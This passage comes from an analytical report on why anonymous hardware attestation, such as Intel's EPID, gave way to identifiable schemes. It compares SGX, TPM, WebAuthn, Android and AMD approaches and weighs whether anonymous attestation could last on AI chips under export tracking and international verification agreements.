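All of Rao's example customers are organisations. The University of California, San Francisco used an SGX-based service to test AI-enhanced medical software on several outside data sets without exposing the patients' data or the AI model. The insurer Swiss Re and the retailer Magnit also used SGX to work with other parties on confidential data. These customers wanted to protect data and software, and Rao does not mention any who wanted to hide which server did the work.

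Intel is also winding down SGX on Windows. In December 2025 it announced that it expected to end service updates for the Windows versions of its SGX development kit, platform software and DCAP by the end of 2026, with a last release in the second half of that year. The Linux versions are unaffected. The customers who have to move include data centres as well as desktop users, since the Windows version of DCAP already required a Xeon processor and Windows Server.

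The shift to servers fits the way Intel removed EPID. Every consumer chip with SGX supported EPID, so every PC with SGX could attest anonymously. Intel left EPID out of the large server chips, whose owners had the least use for it. But Rao doesn't mention anonymity when explaining the shift, and Intel could have moved SGX to servers for commercial reasons without considering whether server customers wanted anonymity.

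### "Where it is not permitted"

Intel goes further on its attestation page, where it recommends ECDSA to enterprises, data centres and cloud providers that need to "prevent platform anonymity where it is not permitted." This implies that some customers had to be able to identify their machines. Intel doesn't name these customers or say who forbids anonymity. The phrase could refer to a law, a contract or a company's own security policy. There seems to be no public example of a regulator requiring SGX servers to be identifiable.

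One documented reason to want identification comes from office computers. Intel describes how a company can use the Intel Unique Platform ID, a feature separate from SGX, to record which employee uses each of its devices, and then let employees reach its systems only from their approved devices. So even on a PC, the value of anonymity depends on who owns the machine. An employer that bought a laptop may want to recognise it, while someone who watches films on her own laptop may not want the film service to recognise it.

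In data centres, customers' best-documented reason for wanting to identify a machine is to find out where it is. SGX and TDX do not protect against an attacker who can attach equipment to the server, and researchers demonstrated such attacks in 2025. A server in somebody's garage can therefore produce a valid quote even after its owner has broken into it. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) argues that customers already rely on the data centre to keep attackers away from the hardware, and should be able to check that the hardware is there.

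The PPID, the permanent number in each platform's certificate, offers a simple way to do this. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), a paper about technologies such as SGX and TDX, proposes that cloud providers keep a list of the PPIDs of their publicly available machines, which users can check quotes against. Google now has a similar public registry for TDX. According to Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, a verifier can look up the PPID from a quote's certificate in this registry to see whether the machine is Google's. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* includes this lookup in its instructions for customers.

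Intel is developing a version that any hosting company could use. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft standard by three Intel employees, describe a signed statement that a particular platform belongs to a named owner. They write that relying parties often need to know whether the cloud provider that claims to host their work really operates the platform. With the hospital's rented server, the check would go like this:

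1. The rental company reads the server's Platform Instance Identity, a second identifier that changes if the owner resets the platform.
2. The company, or somebody the hospital trusts to vouch for it, signs a statement that links this identifier to the company's name and gives an expiry date.
3. The hospital's verifier compares the identifier in the statement with the one in the server's attestation data. If they match, the hospital learns who owns the server.

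Bronk and colleagues' software makes each statement valid for five years unless the signer chooses otherwise, and they recommend keeping the period short. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that if a dishonest operator moved a server out of the data centre after obtaining the statement, the server would continue to pass until the statement expired or the provider updated its inventory.

In all of these cases, the customer wants to know whose machine answered, which does not always require knowing which machine it was. Chen and colleagues describe VC3, an earlier design published in 2015, in which a cloud provider's own enclave adds a second signature to show that the machine belongs to the provider. All of a provider's servers could share the means of making that signature, and the customer would learn the owner's name without being able to tell the servers apart. VC3 used this signature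 alongside Intel's attestation, so some people wanted proof of ownership well before DCAP and could get it without replacing EPID.

### How the Secret Network moved to DCAP

The Secret Network, the blockchain from which van Schaik's team had extracted a master key, left EPID before IAS closed. It announced the move in its notice for version 1.13, which set 14 May 2024 as the deadline for putting the upgrade to a vote and 21 May for the upgrade itself. The notice gave two reasons for the move and did not mention the privacy of the people who ran the machines. The first reason was that Intel was going to withdraw EPID the following year. The second was that DCAP would let the network use 3rd, 4th and 5th Generation Xeon Scalable processors, which promised better performance and lower overall running costs for heavy use.

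Each operator had to test whether its machine could produce a valid DCAP quote. Secret Network told operators in its documentation that a machine might still be able to run if it failed this test but passed the EPID one. It strongly recommended fixing the problem before Intel phased out EPID in April 2025. EPID could therefore serve as a fallback for a little over ten months. The network doesn't seem to have published how much time or new hardware the move required from operators.

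They lost more of their anonymity the next year, for a different reason. On 30 September 2025, researchers published WireTap, a physical attack on 3rd Generation Xeon Scalable servers. The researchers had used it to get a fake enclave accepted on Secret Network's test network, where it could read confidential data. Secret Network responded that it had already stopped accepting new machines, restricted the network to a list of known, trusted machines, and replaced the master key as a precaution.

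Under the plan in Secret Network's *Upcoming Network Upgrades*, members could vote from early November to admit a new machine by its ID. Machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud could join without a vote because the network accepted Azure's assurance that they were in its data centres. In early December, the network would shut out all Xeon E-2100 and E-2200 machines because Intel no longer serviced them. Their operators had roughly two months to find newer servers and submit the IDs. The cost of replacing this hardware came from the network's security policy, not from the closure of IAS.

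Secret Network also blocked every desktop processor, using a code in each quote that shows the processor's family and model. It did not need to know which machine had signed the quote, and it had not needed to in 2022, when it used EPID group IDs to separate vulnerable processor types from safe ones.

### Who lost privacy

Identifiable attestation may make cloud tenants easier to target. Chen and colleagues warned in 2019 that an attacker could use PCK certificates in a co-location attack, which involves renting space on the victim's physical server and trying to learn the victim's secrets through the shared hardware. Suppose the hospital's enclave shows its quote to anyone who connects. An attacker could note the PPID, rent machines from the hospital's cloud provider and check whether any of their quotes contained the same number. A match would indicate shared hardware because, as *Narrowing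 the Gap* points out, virtual machines on the same hardware share one PPID. An unlinkable EPID quote would not have allowed this comparison.

The PPID makes an existing attack easier but isn't necessary for it. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) tested the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and found that sharing a server with a chosen victim was "surprisingly simple and cheap". Older methods of confirming that two programs shared a server had stopped working, but the researchers could still tell because such programs affected each other's performance. A matching PPID would confirm it with more certainty and less effort. The attacker would still have to get secrets out of the enclave, and nobody seems to have reported an attack that used PPIDs this way. The hospital could also reduce the risk by showing its quotes only to people it trusts.

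DCAP made volunteers on blockchain networks easier to track. Someone who ran one server on two networks under different names could have kept those names unlinked with EPID, but with DCAP, anyone who can see quotes from both networks can match the PPIDs. Chen and colleagues had named open blockchains and public clouds as places where an anonymous scheme would still be useful.

But these networks decided in 2025 that they could not trust machines they knew nothing about. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that every network that published a response to the 2025 physical attacks either already controlled who could join or began to do so, and that none promised to stay open to anyone with a valid quote. Phala, whose miners had once used home PCs, announced that it was moving away from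 SGX altogether and stressed that it already controlled admission tightly.

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach explain that such networks need more proof than most cloud customers because their members are strangers who may use false names. A hospital has a contract with its cloud provider and can sue if the provider lies about where a server is, but these networks have no such protection. So although their users had the most obvious interest in anonymity, they also had the strongest reason to demand identification.

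Owners of older PCs that could not produce ECDSA quotes lost attestation altogether when IAS closed. Buying a newer PC doesn't help, because new Core chips have no SGX. In September 2024, Intel was still telling customers that ultra-high-definition discs needed SGX to play. A film service that had relied on IAS would have had to drop the attestation check or stop serving owners of these older PCs.

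These owners were also the people EPID was best suited to protect. But ECDSA did not expose them to tracking, because their machines could not use it.

### Indifference to anonymity or demand for identification

Customers may not have cared whether their servers were anonymous, or they may have insisted that the servers be identifiable. Either would have made it easier for Intel to drop EPID, but only the second would have made EPID unsuitable.

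The evidence that customers were indifferent to anonymity is fairly good, though indirect. SGX's new customers were companies that owned or rented servers, and there was no visible protest when Intel left EPID out of the Xeon Scalable line. Armin, the forum user who asked whether IAS could check ECDSA quotes, acknowledged "losing some privacy guarantees" and did not ask Intel for a replacement. This is only one person's view, but public comments from users facing the change are rare.

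Intel is the main source for the claim that data-centre customers had moved to ECDSA for more control, and many of them had little choice by the time Intel made the claim in 2022. Anyone who wanted the large enclaves of a Xeon Scalable server had to use ECDSA, whatever they thought of anonymity. The Secret Network's move is weak evidence of a preference too, because the network wanted faster processors and faced a deadline.

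From late 2018 to 2021, customers with Xeon E servers could choose between EPID and ECDSA. If most of them chose ECDSA even where they had good internet access and could easily use IAS, that would be much better evidence that anonymity did not matter to them. Intel doesn't seem to have published figures on how many customers chose each scheme. It evidently knew that some still needed EPID, because it describes the Xeon E line in its processor list as well suited to "workloads requiring Intel EPID-based attestation". It doesn't specify there whether those customers valued anonymity or had old software that they didn't want to rewrite.

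There is much less evidence that customers demanded identification before 2021, mainly the remark in Intel's 2019 orientation guide about requirements that conflicted with EPID's privacy. The detailed cases, such as Google's registry and the Secret Network's list of approved machines, came at least four years after Intel dropped EPID from its large servers, and are largely responses to physical attacks that researchers published in 2025. These cases show that identifiable certificates turned out to be useful, but they can't explain why Intel chose them.

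EPID could also have met several of the needs that customers have since described:

| What the relying party wants to know | Could EPID have helped? |
|---|---|
| Is this an acceptable type of processor? | Yes, through the group ID |
| Does it belong to a particular cloud provider? | Yes, with a second signature from the provider |
| Is it a machine we approved earlier? | Yes, in linkable mode, until the machine gets a new EPID key |
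| Is it on a list of machines that another organisation compiled? | Not from the quote alone, because each IAS customer sees a different pseudonym |

Only the last of these needs an identifier that different organisations can share. Google's registry uses one, and Intel's ownership statements would too. A data centre that just wanted to recognise its own servers could have registered as an IAS customer, recorded each server's pseudonym and repeated the process whenever the servers received new keys. This would have been more tedious than using a permanent number.

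The documents are therefore much stronger evidence that data-centre customers were indifferent to anonymity than that they wanted identification. If customers were indifferent, Intel would not have had to remove EPID, but it would have had little reason to build and maintain a second attestation system for its large servers.

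## Whether anonymity lasted in other attestation schemes

SGX's later customers ran servers and had little use for anonymity, so Intel's change may not be typical of attestation. Phones, laptops and security keys are a better test, because anyone who can track one of these devices can track its owner. If attestation on these devices also lost its anonymity, the preferences of server customers can't fully explain the loss.

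### DAA in security chips

DAA, the scheme that EPID extends, has been part of the TPM specification for more than twenty years. The 2025 survey *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* names DAA and EPID as the biggest real-world uses of this family of cryptography, with billions of devices between them. But that figure counts chips that contain the algorithm, whether or not any service has ever requested it.

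There is little evidence that direct anonymous attestation (DAA) has been used in practice. In a message to a cryptography mailing list, *Is DAA (direct anonymous attestion) being used?*, Perlman (2016) listed the deployed uses of TPMs that she knew of: BitLocker disk encryption and imitating a smart card. Neither used DAA, and she asked whether anything else did. There seems to be no public example since then of a large service that relies on it.

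Services that use TPM attestation usually rely on an intermediary called a Privacy CA. Each TPM has a unique endorsement key and generates a separate attestation key. The Privacy CA checks the endorsement key and issues a certificate for the attestation key. The verifier sees only this certificate. If the chip turns out to be compromised, the Privacy CA can revoke the certificate and refuse to issue another. Windows obtains TPM attestation certificates from a Microsoft service in a similar way. *Trust-in-the-Middle* (2015), a paper about login proxies, explains that most work uses a Privacy CA instead of DAA because DAA is complex.

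A Privacy CA learns which platform it is certifying, and everyone has to trust it completely. According to FIDIS, a European research network on identity, this weakness led the Trusted Computing Group to DAA. DAA removed the need for the intermediary, but most of the industry kept using one.

DAA still requires some trust in the chip. In *Subversion-Resilient Enhanced Privacy ID*, Faonio, Fiore and colleagues point out that a tampered chip could hide identifying information in the random numbers it uses in its signatures. They propose a separate component, on the same machine or elsewhere on the owner's network, that re-randomises each signature before it reaches the verifier.

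*Direct Anonymous Attestation in the Wild* (Casey, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype that used DAA with real TPMs, for cars that broadcast messages to one another. Other cars need to know that a message comes from genuine equipment, but nobody should be able to track a car by its messages. The prototype used DAA to certify a temporary key, which took about 420 milliseconds, and then signed each message with that key using ordinary ECDSA, which took about 80 milliseconds.

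Casey and colleagues listed several difficulties with DAA, but speed was not one of them. TPMs built to different versions of the specification produced different DAA signatures, so the software had to handle each kind. The elliptic curve in the chips gave about 85 bits of security instead of the intended 128, and TPMs did not implement the stronger curve in the standard. Few software libraries supported the mathematics, and the documentation they were working from ran to more than 1,600 pages. Casey and colleagues also found a flaw in the join protocol that let an attacker with one TPM's endorsement key undermine the guarantees for all the others, and they had a fix for it.

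Intel had an easier task with EPID because it made the chips, wrote the quoting enclave, issued the keys and ran the verifier. DAA needed several chip makers, an issuer and the services to agree on one version. This is probably why SGX customers used EPID routinely while DAA went unused in far more machines.

### ECDAA in the WebAuthn login standard

WebAuthn is a web standard for logging in with a security key, phone or laptop. When someone registers a device with a website, the device creates a key pair for that site and can attest to its make and model. The standard's first edition, from March 2019, let devices attest with ECDAA, an elliptic-curve version of DAA from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards.

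ECDAA was more private than ordinary DAA because it left out the named base, which lets a verifier recognise a returning chip. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2021) explains that each login key belongs to one website, so the attestation has to be equally unlinkable. Leaving out the named base also weakened revocation, since a website could block a stolen attestation key only after somebody had found the key.

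Before the standard was final, Paragon Initiative Enterprises' *Security Concerns Surrounding WebAuthn* (2018) advised developers not to implement ECDAA yet. The consultancy objected that the specification did not require devices to reject malformed curve points, that it relied on random numbers that careless programmers could generate badly, and that its 256-bit curve offered perhaps 96 bits of security. It later called these fixable design complaints, not catastrophic flaws. It had also heard that the FIDO Alliance itself had not implemented ECDAA.

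Nearly two years later, on 28 April 2020, de Water (2020) still found no support for ECDAA in the source code of Chromium or Firefox, or in FIDO's database of devices, and suggested deleting it from WebAuthn in *Remove ECDAA?*. Jones (2020) replied the next day that the working group had already decided not to register an identifier for the algorithm, which made it unusable. Langley (2020) deleted it on 27 May in *Remove mentions of ECDAA*. WebAuthn Level 2, the first edition without it, became an official recommendation of the web standards body W3C on 8 April 2021 (W3C, 2021).

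The documented reason for dropping ECDAA is therefore that nobody had implemented it. The security criticism may have discouraged people from doing so, but the consultancy had suggested fixes, and de Water saw no sign that anyone had made them. The burden of revocation played no part, since there were no devices to revoke.

The working group did not give up on privacy when it removed ECDAA. Seltzer, in a request for reviews of Level 2, listed two new kinds of attestation. One is for enterprises and can identify individual devices, so that a company can recognise the ones it gave its staff. The other came from Apple and hides the device behind an intermediary. Janssen Project's *Platform Authenticator Support*, documentation for open-source login software, explains that Apple's certificate authority receives the new public key and a hash of the registration data, issues a certificate for that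 one key, and stores neither. Two websites therefore see unrelated certificates. (Apple provides no attestation for ordinary passkeys that sync through iCloud, so many of its users' logins no longer involve this certificate.)

### One key for a whole batch of devices

A much simpler way to keep a device anonymous is to put the same private key and certificate in many devices. The signature is ordinary, and the verifier learns only which batch the device came from. Yubico's *WebAuthn Attestation and Authenticator Metadata* explains that all YubiKey 5 devices from one production batch share a certificate, and that FIDO guidance recommends at least 100,000 devices per certificate.

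However, a verifier can't distinguish a thief who has extracted the key from an honest owner in the batch, so it can only block the thief by rejecting everyone in the batch. Ackermann (2019), in *Attestation privacy advice creates large scale security risks*, imagined a manufacturer that put one key in ten million devices. A single theft would force it to revoke all ten million. With batches of 100,000, the same theft would affect only 1% of the devices, but each device would be anonymous within a smaller group.

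W3C's current *Web Authentication* specification requires the issuer to revoke an attestation certificate if its private key is compromised. The manufacturer may be able to send out new keys in a firmware update. If it can't, websites may never be able to trust attestations from the affected devices again. EPID handled this case far better, because a verifier with the stolen key could recognise signatures made with it and continue to accept other devices' signatures.

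This is tolerable for FIDO because most consumer websites do not require attestation, so owners of revoked devices can usually still log in. It was a bigger problem for phones. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that manufacturers had to install a batch key from Google on every device with Android 8.0 or later. Google publishes a single list of the keys it has revoked or suspended, and apps or their servers are supposed to check it.

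Some manufacturers let their keys leak. According to *Leaked Keyboxes*, guidance from the software company A-SIT Plus, this happened when manufacturers or their suppliers put unencrypted key files on production phones, against Google's rules. People copied the files to other phones, often so that a phone with modified software would pass an app's checks, and a black market in the files developed. Google often revoked a traded key within days or a couple of weeks, but every revocation could also shut out honest owners whose phones had the same key.

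### What Android did next

Google began to replace batch keys with Android 12. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, gives two main reasons: Google wanted to restore trust in phones after a compromise, and it wanted manufacturers to stop handling private keys in their factories. The new system works like this:

1. Each phone generates a permanent key pair of its own. The manufacturer collects the public key in the factory and uploads it to Google, while the private key stays in the phone's secure hardware.
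2. Once the phone is online, it generates a supply of attestation keys and signs a request for certificates, using its permanent identity.
3. One Google server checks that the request comes from a genuine phone, without seeing the attestation keys. Google's system then issues certificates for those keys.
4. The phone gives each app a different attestation key and certificate, and gets new ones when they expire.

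The permanent key is as identifying as Intel's PPID. In a design document, Google describes the phone's underlying secret and the values derived from it as "unique, immutable, unspoofable hardware-bound identifiers", and it therefore restricts which parts of the system can use them. Apps receive only the temporary certificates. Google knows which phones request certificates, but Bires explains that Google can't match a certificate to the phone that requested it, because the work is divided between servers. Outsiders have to trust Google to keep those servers separate.

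Willden (2023) acknowledged that this arrangement treats a browser as one app, so every website it visited would see the same certificate for about 30 days. He thought this was slightly worse for privacy than a batch key. Google was considering a separate certificate for each site.

Google now cuts off compromised phones mainly by letting their certificates expire. If it learns that certain phones run compromised software, it stops issuing them new certificates until their owners install a fix, and other phones are unaffected. Bires put the usual lifetime of a certificate at up to two months, so a compromised phone may keep passing attestation for some weeks unless Google also revokes the phone's current certificate.

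A single cheating phone is harder to stop. If investigators have only one of its attestation certificates, Google can revoke that certificate, but on Bires's account it can't tell which phone to refuse next time, so the phone could get another. EPID's signature revocation list did not have this weakness, because one suspicious signature was enough to block the key that made it.

The system is widely used, and Willden counted about 100 million phones using it in April 2023. Google had planned to require it from Android 13, but A-SIT Plus dates the requirement for devices to Android 15. According to Bayton's *Key attestation root certificate change*, a guide for people who manage company phones, verifiers needed a new root certificate by 10 April 2026 to accept phones that use the system, which include most modern Android devices. Older phones with factory-installed keys still use the old root.

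Google and Intel had similar trouble with stolen keys, and Google's published reasons show that revocation can lead a company to replace its attestation system. But Google kept phones anonymous to apps. It could do so partly because phones are normally online and their owners already depend on Google. This solution would have been much less attractive to a data centre operator that wanted to keep its servers off the internet and do without Intel's services.

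### AMD's key for cloud providers

AMD offers cloud companies some anonymity for their servers without using a group signature. Its SEV-SNP protects whole virtual machines, and the processor signs an attestation report much as an SGX platform signs a quote. By default, the processor signs with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives from a secret in the chip and the chip's patch level. AMD's certificate for the VCEK includes the chip's ID, so the customer can recognise the chip, as with Intel's PCK certificate.

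A cloud provider can use a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) instead. AMD derives these keys from secret seeds it keeps for each enrolled provider. The provider loads an encrypted key onto its servers. The certificate names the provider, not the chip, and the provider can set the firmware to replace the chip ID in each report with zeros. Both kinds of key make ordinary ECDSA signatures.

Amazon's cloud signs its SEV-SNP reports with a VLEK. If the hospital rented a server there, it would learn that its software was running on a genuine AMD processor in Amazon's fleet, at a certain patch level, but not which processor. Amazon would still know where it had placed the hospital's virtual machine.

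A VLEK is in effect a batch key for one provider's fleet, and it has the same weakness as other batch keys. An attacker who extracted one could pose as any of the provider's servers with the same kind of chip and patch level, and revoking the key's certificate would affect all of those servers. Theft is less likely than with phones because the provider controls its buildings, but it is still possible.

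AMD does not seem to have published its reasons for offering the key. A provider might want to keep customers from counting or recognising its machines, or just to avoid fetching a certificate for each chip. The VLEK still lets cloud customers check whose machine they are using, which is the need they describe most often. Intel could therefore have given up EPID without making each server identifiable to cloud customers.

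### Services and enclaves that hide a certificate

Intel's newer servers can produce only identifiable quotes, but a service between the servers and their customers could check the quote and the PCK certificate, then issue a signed token that confirms the result and leaves out the PPID. The token would also have to cover the enclave's public key, or the rental company could attach the token to its own program.

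The service would learn the server's identity and could record which tokens went to which server. It could then cancel a revoked server's tokens at once, but it could also trace the server. If it kept no record, it could only refuse to issue new ones to a revoked server, so if tokens lasted a day, that server might keep working for up to a day.

In some login systems, the issuer signs tokens blindly, so it can't recognise them later or keep a useful record of them. Privacy Pass works this way. According to *Privacy-Preserving Authentication*, Privacy Pass's users include Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks. Apple's Private Access Tokens combine blind signing with device checks. Apple confirms that the device is genuine, a different company signs the token, and the website receives a token that identifies neither the device nor its owner.

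In the version of OPERA that Chen and colleagues sketched for DCAP, the issuing enclave takes over the service's role and checks each server's PCK certificate without recording it. The design depends on the security of the machine hosting this enclave, because anyone who broke into the enclave could record identities and admit fake members.

The issuing enclave would check a hidden server against Intel's certificate revocation list (CRL) when the server joined and periodically afterwards. Customers could refuse a quote if the last check was too old. OPERA's own group would also have EPID's two revocation lists. All the EPID code runs as software inside enclaves, so the processor needs only ordinary DCAP support. Chen and colleagues saw no major obstacle to doing the same on AMD's chips, but nobody seems to run such a service on DCAP today.

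### Proving that a valid certificate exists

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the intermediary. The server's operator would produce a normal DCAP quote, then prove that it has a quote with a particular enclave measurement and public key, and that a valid chain of signatures connects that quote to Intel's root. The proof would conceal the PCK certificate, as well as the attestation public key and the QE_ID, either of which would link two quotes from the same server. Only the operator would handle the identifying quote.

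The operator would also have to prove that its certificate was not on Intel's current CRL. One standard method is to sort the revoked serial numbers, combine them into a tree of hashes, and prove that the hidden serial number falls between two neighbouring entries. With a million entries, this takes about twenty hashes for each neighbour, whereas EPID would have needed a separate proof for every entry on its signature list. The customer still has to check that the tree matches Intel's latest list.

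Intel could revoke a seized server by its serial number, even if nobody had found the stolen key or a signature from it. But if the only evidence of a theft were a forged attestation hidden behind a proof, Intel could not tell which certificate to revoke. The TEE.fail bot's fake quotes exposed its certificate, and the bot would have been harder to stop if a proof had hidden them.

Cloudflare worked on such a proof for security keys because it preferred not to learn the manufacturer at all, and some manufacturers sell too few devices to fill a batch of 100,000. In 2025, Google added a related proof to its Wallet app, which lets people prove their age without revealing their identity document. The document needs only an ordinary ECDSA signature. Blockchain developers, including Automata, already generate proofs that a DCAP quote is valid, mainly because checking the whole quote on a blockchain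 is expensive. The tools for hiding an SGX server's certificate therefore largely exist, but no cloud provider seems to offer them to customers.

### Which forms of anonymity survived

| Scheme | Who can still identify the device | How to block a compromised device | Special cryptography in the chip | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAA in TPMs | Nobody, from the signature | List its stolen key, or its pseudonym at one verifier | Yes | Little sign of it |
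| ECDAA in WebAuthn | Nobody, from the signature | List its stolen key | Yes | No, removed in 2020 |
| Batch key | Nobody, within the batch | Revoke the whole batch | No | Yes |
| Android's temporary certificates | Google sees the phone but not which certificate it received | Stop issuing certificates to it | No | Yes |
| AMD's provider key | The provider, from its own records | Revoke the key for every server that has it | No | Yes |
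| OPERA on DCAP | The issuing enclave | Refuse it at the next check, or list its key or signature | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a certificate | Whoever produces the proof | Add its serial number to the CRL | No | Not for hiding servers |

Anonymity has lasted reasonably well in other attestation schemes, especially on personal devices, but group signatures made inside the chip have not. EPID seems to have been the main group signature scheme routinely used for attestation. In the schemes now in wide use, the hardware makes ordinary signatures, and devices stay anonymous by sharing a key or by attesting through a company their users already trust. These schemes give weaker guarantees than EPID because a shared key is hard to revoke and a company could break its promise to keep no records.

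Intel's decision to stop using a group signature therefore fits a general pattern. The TPM and WebAuthn cases suggest that few people wanted this kind of cryptography enough to put up with its complexity. Other schemes also had difficulty revoking anonymous devices, but Google responded by changing who could see a phone's identity while still hiding it from apps. Intel went further than Google or Apple by putting a permanent identifier in the standard quote, where every recipient can read it. AMD's default report also identifies the chip, but AMD offers cloud providers a key that hides the chip's identity. The needs of data centres explain Intel's choice better than any limit of anonymous attestation does.

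## Whether anonymous attestation of AI chips would last

Advanced AI chips mostly run in data centres, whose owners had little use for EPID's anonymity. If only their needs mattered, anonymous attestation would be unlikely to last on AI chips. But attestation could also serve two purposes for AI chips that it never served for SGX. Governments now want to know where these chips are, and some researchers propose that rival states use attestation to check each other's compliance with agreements on AI. Export control enforcers have a reason to identify every chip, while a state under inspection might refuse to have its chips identified.

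### How NVIDIA's chips attest now

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs, which do much of the world's AI work, attest with ordinary identifiable certificates. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of these chips, explains that each GPU has a unique Device Identity Key fused into its hardware and a matching certificate. The GPU derives a separate attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. It certifies the attestation key with its device key, then signs attestation reports with the attestation key. Three more certificates connect the GPU's certificate to NVIDIA's root.

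The customer's software runs in a virtual machine that the server's main processor protects with a technology such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. A verifier in that virtual machine checks the certificates and compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, this check typically happens once, at startup, before the customer releases any secrets, such as the key to an AI model.

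NVIDIA has kept the same design for more than one generation. Its *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* says that Blackwell chips attest exactly as older Hopper chips do.

Several parties can see a GPU's certificate. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) advises the data-centre operator to attest its hardware before creating virtual machines, and the customer to attest it again afterwards. If the customer uses an outside verification service, such as NVIDIA's or Intel's, that company also receives the evidence. A relying party that sees only the final result may still be able to recognise the GPU. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a "Universal Entity Id" in the result, and such an ID belongs to one device under the token standard that NVIDIA follows.

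NVIDIA handles revocation through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The verifier sends NVIDIA a certificate's serial number and receives a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for one day. If other answers last as long, a verifier that respects the expiry time would accept a revoked GPU for a day at most. The hospital, by contrast, could have relied on its outdated CRL for weeks.

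However, OCSP gives the manufacturer more information than a CRL does. A verifier with a CRL downloads the whole list and looks up the serial number privately, but with OCSP it has to tell NVIDIA which certificate it is checking. NVIDIA could therefore record which GPUs attest, when, and from which network address. Intel could not routinely do this under either of its SGX schemes.

### US proposals to track chips

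The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The number is very uncertain because researchers must infer it from the cases that investigators and journalists have uncovered.

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). It would require chip companies to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips (Rehman, *Basic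 Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The department could choose from several kinds, including periodic on-site audits and location checks over the internet.

The act's supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported on 15 July that a package of Senate amendments would include the act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October. Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiations over the Chip Security Act were continuing and that she expected the final text in December.

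The chip industry's trade association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the act's sponsors, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm his account. Foster had earlier told Reuters that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of the necessary technology. He plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

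Tavenner's article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He and two colleagues compared five kinds of location check and found that only physical inspections and ping-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in every one ping-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. Feldgoise cautioned that ping-based checks have serious limitations too.

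A ping-based check estimates a chip's location from how quickly it replies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a server in a known place that sends the chip a unique message, which the chip signs and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is probably within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Without the signature, any nearby computer could reply in the chip's place.

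If these signatures were unlinkable, the check would be easy to cheat. A company abroad could buy 1,000 GPUs, secretly resell 999 of them to smugglers, and use the remaining one to answer all 1,000 pings. The server could not detect that the same chip had signed every reply. With identifying certificates, it could detect that 999 serial numbers were missing.

### The case that anonymity would not last

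Identifiable attestation already works on AI chips, and few buyers seem to want anonymity. The buyers are mostly cloud companies and AI developers, which keep inventories of their own machines. Their customers care whose machine they are using but don't need to conceal which one it is. To offer anonymity, a chip maker would have to design, test and support a group signature that its buyers had not asked for. DAA in TPMs and ECDAA in WebAuthn both failed in roughly these circumstances.

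Export enforcement makes the case stronger, because investigators who find a GPU in the wrong country can use its serial number to trace its earlier sales, which they couldn't do if they knew only that the GPU was genuine. Feldgoise explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests combining location checks with a central registry of chips, which would need a permanent identity for each one.

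The US government could also forbid an anonymous mode on exported chips. It would have good reason to, because smugglers would be the most eager to use it.

### The case that anonymity could last

SGX's customers could not make Intel keep EPID, but a state can refuse to sign an agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the central difficulty in verifying an agreement as getting evidence that is good enough to show compliance but does not expose commercial or national-security secrets.

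Suppose two rival states agree to limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how the inspected state's chips could sign certificates that confirm which code and data produced a model. If each certificate also identified the chip, inspectors who collected serial numbers for months could estimate the size of the state's fleet and see when chips moved between sites. With leaked sales records, they could also work out which companies had bought the chips. A state that feared sabotage might worry that its rival would use this information to choose targets.

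That state would have the motive and the power to insist on anonymity. The requirement might also last longer than a product feature like EPID, because neither side could drop it without the other's consent, whereas Intel could stop supporting EPID on its own.

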